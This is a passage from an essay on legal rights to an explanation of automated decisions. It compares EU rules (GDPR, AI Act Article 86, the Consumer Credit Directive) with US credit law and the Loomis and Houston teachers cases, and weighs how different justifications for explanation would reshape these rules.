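Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and newer laws for particular sectors increasingly do. The Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of creditworthiness that *involves* automated processing. A consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own point of view and request a review. For the woman refused a loan, this is probably the most useful of the EU rules, because it applies whether or not an officer took part. In *The Right to Explanation*, Dirutigliano and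 Baldini (2025) describe a similar rule for people who work through online platforms, which combines an explanation with a human review.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The proposal would have confirmed that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the AI Act changes from this proposal to pass them before August 2026. The GDPR changes are still not law. In March 2026 the campaign group EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* that member states seemed to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure from their draft. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member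 states' agreed position on 21 October, and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the Parliament come next.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

A 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to explain why they refuse credit. Congress passed it long before lenders used machine learning. The Senate committee that recommended it thought lenders would discriminate less if they knew they had to explain their refusals. It also expected applicants to learn how to improve their credit and to correct mistakes in the lender's information. All three are reasons to value explanation as a means, but only the last depends on the lender having made a mistake.

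Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary says that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender must give reasons however accurate its scoring is, even if the applicant would certainly have defaulted or has no grounds to challenge the refusal.

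The lender doesn't have to tell the applicant how or why a factor counted against her. In the commentary's example, the lender must disclose that it refused her because of the age of her car, even if she can't see what this has to do with repaying a loan. In Vredenburgh's terms, the law guarantees a causal explanation but not a normative one. The applicant can use the reason to plan, by replacing the car or choosing another lender, but she can't tell from it whether the rule is a good one.

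The law requires lenders to identify the principal reasons for each refusal accurately, but it does not require anyone to understand the whole model, so Amodei's remark that the law keeps lenders from using models nobody understands is too strong. Many lenders could try to comply by applying a post hoc explanation method to an opaque model. Whether that is lawful should depend on how accurately the method identifies the factors behind the model's decision, since a method that names the wrong factors does not give the applicant the principal reasons.

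In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, said in guidance that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that they may not simply pick the nearest reason from a sample form. The guidance interprets existing law, so if a later administration withdrew it, lenders would still have the duty in the statute and Regulation B, although enforcement would be less likely.

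### A prison sentence and a teacher's score

American courts have also had to decide whether the Constitution lets public bodies use secret scores. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He pleaded guilty to lesser offences, including trying to flee a traffic officer. COMPAS, a risk assessment program whose maker, Northpointe, keeps its workings secret, rated him as high risk. The judge mentioned the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score if nobody would tell him how the program had calculated it.

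The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the information that went into the program, since it came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it limited how judges may use the scores. They may not rely on a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The report must also include a warning that the method is secret and that studies have raised questions about whether it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.

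Checking the inputs is a poor substitute for knowing how the program used them. By the Wisconsin court's reasoning, the woman in the Robodebt example would have had a fair chance to challenge her debt, even though the only error was in the step she could not see. The warnings are also addressed to the judge, so they protect the defendant only if the judge changes how she uses the score. Yin's experiment with accuracy figures gives some reason to doubt that she would.

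Teachers in Houston did better in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Their school district rated them with a program that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and used the ratings when deciding whose contracts to end. The company that supplied the program treated its method as a trade secret. A federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores, but rejected their claim that the program was too unreliable to be a rational way of rating them. The district later settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

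The Houston judge thought the supplier could keep its secrets, because the proper remedy was to stop the district from basing dismissals on them. The Court of Justice lets the company keep using its model and has an authority decide how much to disclose. The Houston approach protects people better if officials are likely to misjudge what a person needs to know, but it is harder to apply to private lenders, who are not bound by the same constitutional rules.

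Both American cases were about the risk of mistakes. US courts usually apply a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what a fair procedure requires. They weigh the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and how far added safeguards would reduce it, and the burden on the government. In the perfect-record case, there is no risk to reduce, so an explanation would add nothing under this test.

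*Carey v. Piphus* (1978) supports the opposite view. Chicago schools had suspended students without a proper hearing, and the US Supreme Court held that the students should receive up to one dollar in damages even if they deserved their suspensions. This small sum recognizes the wrong without measuring its severity. The Court said the right to a fair procedure does not depend on whether the person had a good case. Of these cases, this one most clearly recognizes that a correct result does not cure an unfair procedure. But it concerned hearings, so using it to support a right to explanation requires the same extra step as Meyerson and Mackenzie's argument.

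### Explanations for supervisors and regulators

Other rules require information to go to people who can make a system safer, but not to the person the system judges. The AI Act will require suppliers to design each high-risk system so that the staff who oversee it can interpret its outputs, recognise its limits, resist deferring to it, and override or stop it. Legislators have postponed these duties to December 2027.

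The July 2026 amendments also empowered the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises certain AI systems, to order companies to provide access to those systems and "explanations" relating to them. Its officials can question staff during inspections, and the Office can impose daily penalties until the company gives correct and complete answers. These explanations don't have to be short or simple, so an engineer's account that would be useless to CK could be what an inspector needs.

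EU law requires developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the European Commission when they know they are building one, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Neither set of rules gives individuals the right to know why a model produced a particular answer. Nor do the rules require developers to understand their models' internal workings, so a company can comply largely through behavioural tests. Mechanistic interpretability would become legally necessary only if regulators decided that such tests were not good enough evidence.

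| Rule | Who gets the explanation | What it must cover | If the decision is correct and final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person judged | Procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Duty remains, but its main purpose is gone |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Duty remains |
| US credit law | The refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | Duty remains, and reasons still help her plan |
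| US fair-procedure cases | The defendant or employee | Enough to check for mistakes | Little reason to explain under the usual test |
| AI Act oversight duties | Staff who use the system | How to interpret and override outputs | Duty remains, to guard against later errors |
| AI Office powers | The regulator | Whatever the Office properly orders | Office can still ask |

The rules that protect individuals most firmly require an explanation whether or not the decision was right. If only wrong decisions had to be explained, a regulator would have to check each decision before knowing whether the bank owed an explanation, and an applicant would have to prove an error before learning enough to find it. Someone who values explanation only as a means can therefore support all of these rules.

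### Whether individual rights are an illusion

Edwards and Veale (2017) warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that a right to explanation may give people only the illusion of a remedy. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use it. An explanation of one decision is also unlikely to reveal harm to a group, since a refused loan applicant cannot see how the bank treated everyone else. Edwards and Veale feared that legislators would create such a right and think they had dealt with the problem. They put more hope in duties that apply before anyone complains, such as assessing a system's likely effects and certifying it, and in organisations that can act for many people at once.

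CK's case supports much of this. The ruling of February 2025 came more than five years after her first court victory, in a dispute over a €10-a-month contract that almost anyone else would have sought from another phone company. Even then, the Court of Justice had only interpreted the law, and the case had to go back to Vienna for a decision, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

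But the ruling also binds other EU courts facing the same question, so people who never sue may benefit from CK's persistence. Deanna Amato's case did something similar for people with Robodebt debts. Individuals can also notice things that an audit misses. CK knew that the agency had given her a very good score and that the phone company had refused her anyway, a contradiction that would not appear in average accuracy figures. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations bring complaints on people's behalf, so it matters less whether each person can fight alone.

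Edwards and Veale are right that an individual right should not be the main protection against bad systems. They give less reason to abolish it, because the duties they prefer also depend on someone noticing when companies fail to meet them. Their objection overlaps with Karlan and Kugelberg's claim that other measures often work better. Legislators could answer both objections by paying for advisers who bring test cases and by giving data protection authorities enough technical staff to check what companies tell them.

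The objection also assumes that an explanation is meant as a remedy. Someone who believes people are owed an understanding of what happens to them could accept that few would use a right to explanation and that hardly any would overturn a decision with it. She would worry much more about explanations that are false or that people can't understand.

### How each view would change the rules

On the decision-subject view, the biggest gap in American credit law is that lenders need not say why a factor matters. Regulation B could require them to publish their reasons for using each important factor, so that an applicant refused credit because of her car's age could ask whether that predicts default. In the EU, defenders of this view would give everyone the protection that borrowers now have when a loan officer and a model both contribute to the decision. They would also bar companies from giving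 only a counterfactual when it omits the main reason for a refusal. They could accept narrower duties where people can easily go elsewhere.

The legitimacy view would add explanations for the public. A private letter to CK does not show anyone else whether credit agencies use their power properly, and when an authority examines a trade secret in private, the public has to trust its conclusion. Lazar's publicity requirement would favour published accounts of each system's aims, data and results, with the strictest rules for government. A court that accepted his argument would find *Loomis* hard to defend, since the state used a score that neither the judge nor the public could examine. The court would have less reason to order that a borrower be told in detail why she was refused credit.

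A legislature that adopted the intrinsic view would object to making the right to an explanation depend on harm. Article 86 covers only people who think a decision has harmed them, and American credit law requires lenders to give reasons to applicants they refuse. But an applicant who gets a loan may understand the decision no better than one who doesn't. The legislature would therefore extend the right to important favourable decisions and would not let a company avoid explaining a decision by offering a better outcome. The intrinsic view alone does not settle how much detail people are owed or how much accuracy to give up for it.

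Supporters of the oversight view would change these requirements the most. They would keep letters to applicants only where they uncover errors that audits miss, and might exempt systems with a well-tested record. They would regret that the EU postponed the duties meant to help staff supervise high-risk systems. They should also want those duties to require results, so that a bank could not comply by showing its officers an explanation without testing whether it helps them.

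Supporters of every view need the explanations to be true, and the existing rules give regulators a basis for checking that they are. The GDPR covers the procedure "actually applied", and Regulation B covers the factors the lender actually scored. A regulator could therefore ask lenders to measure how often their explanations match the model's decisions, and to report the figure for refused applicants separately, since it can be much lower than the overall figure.
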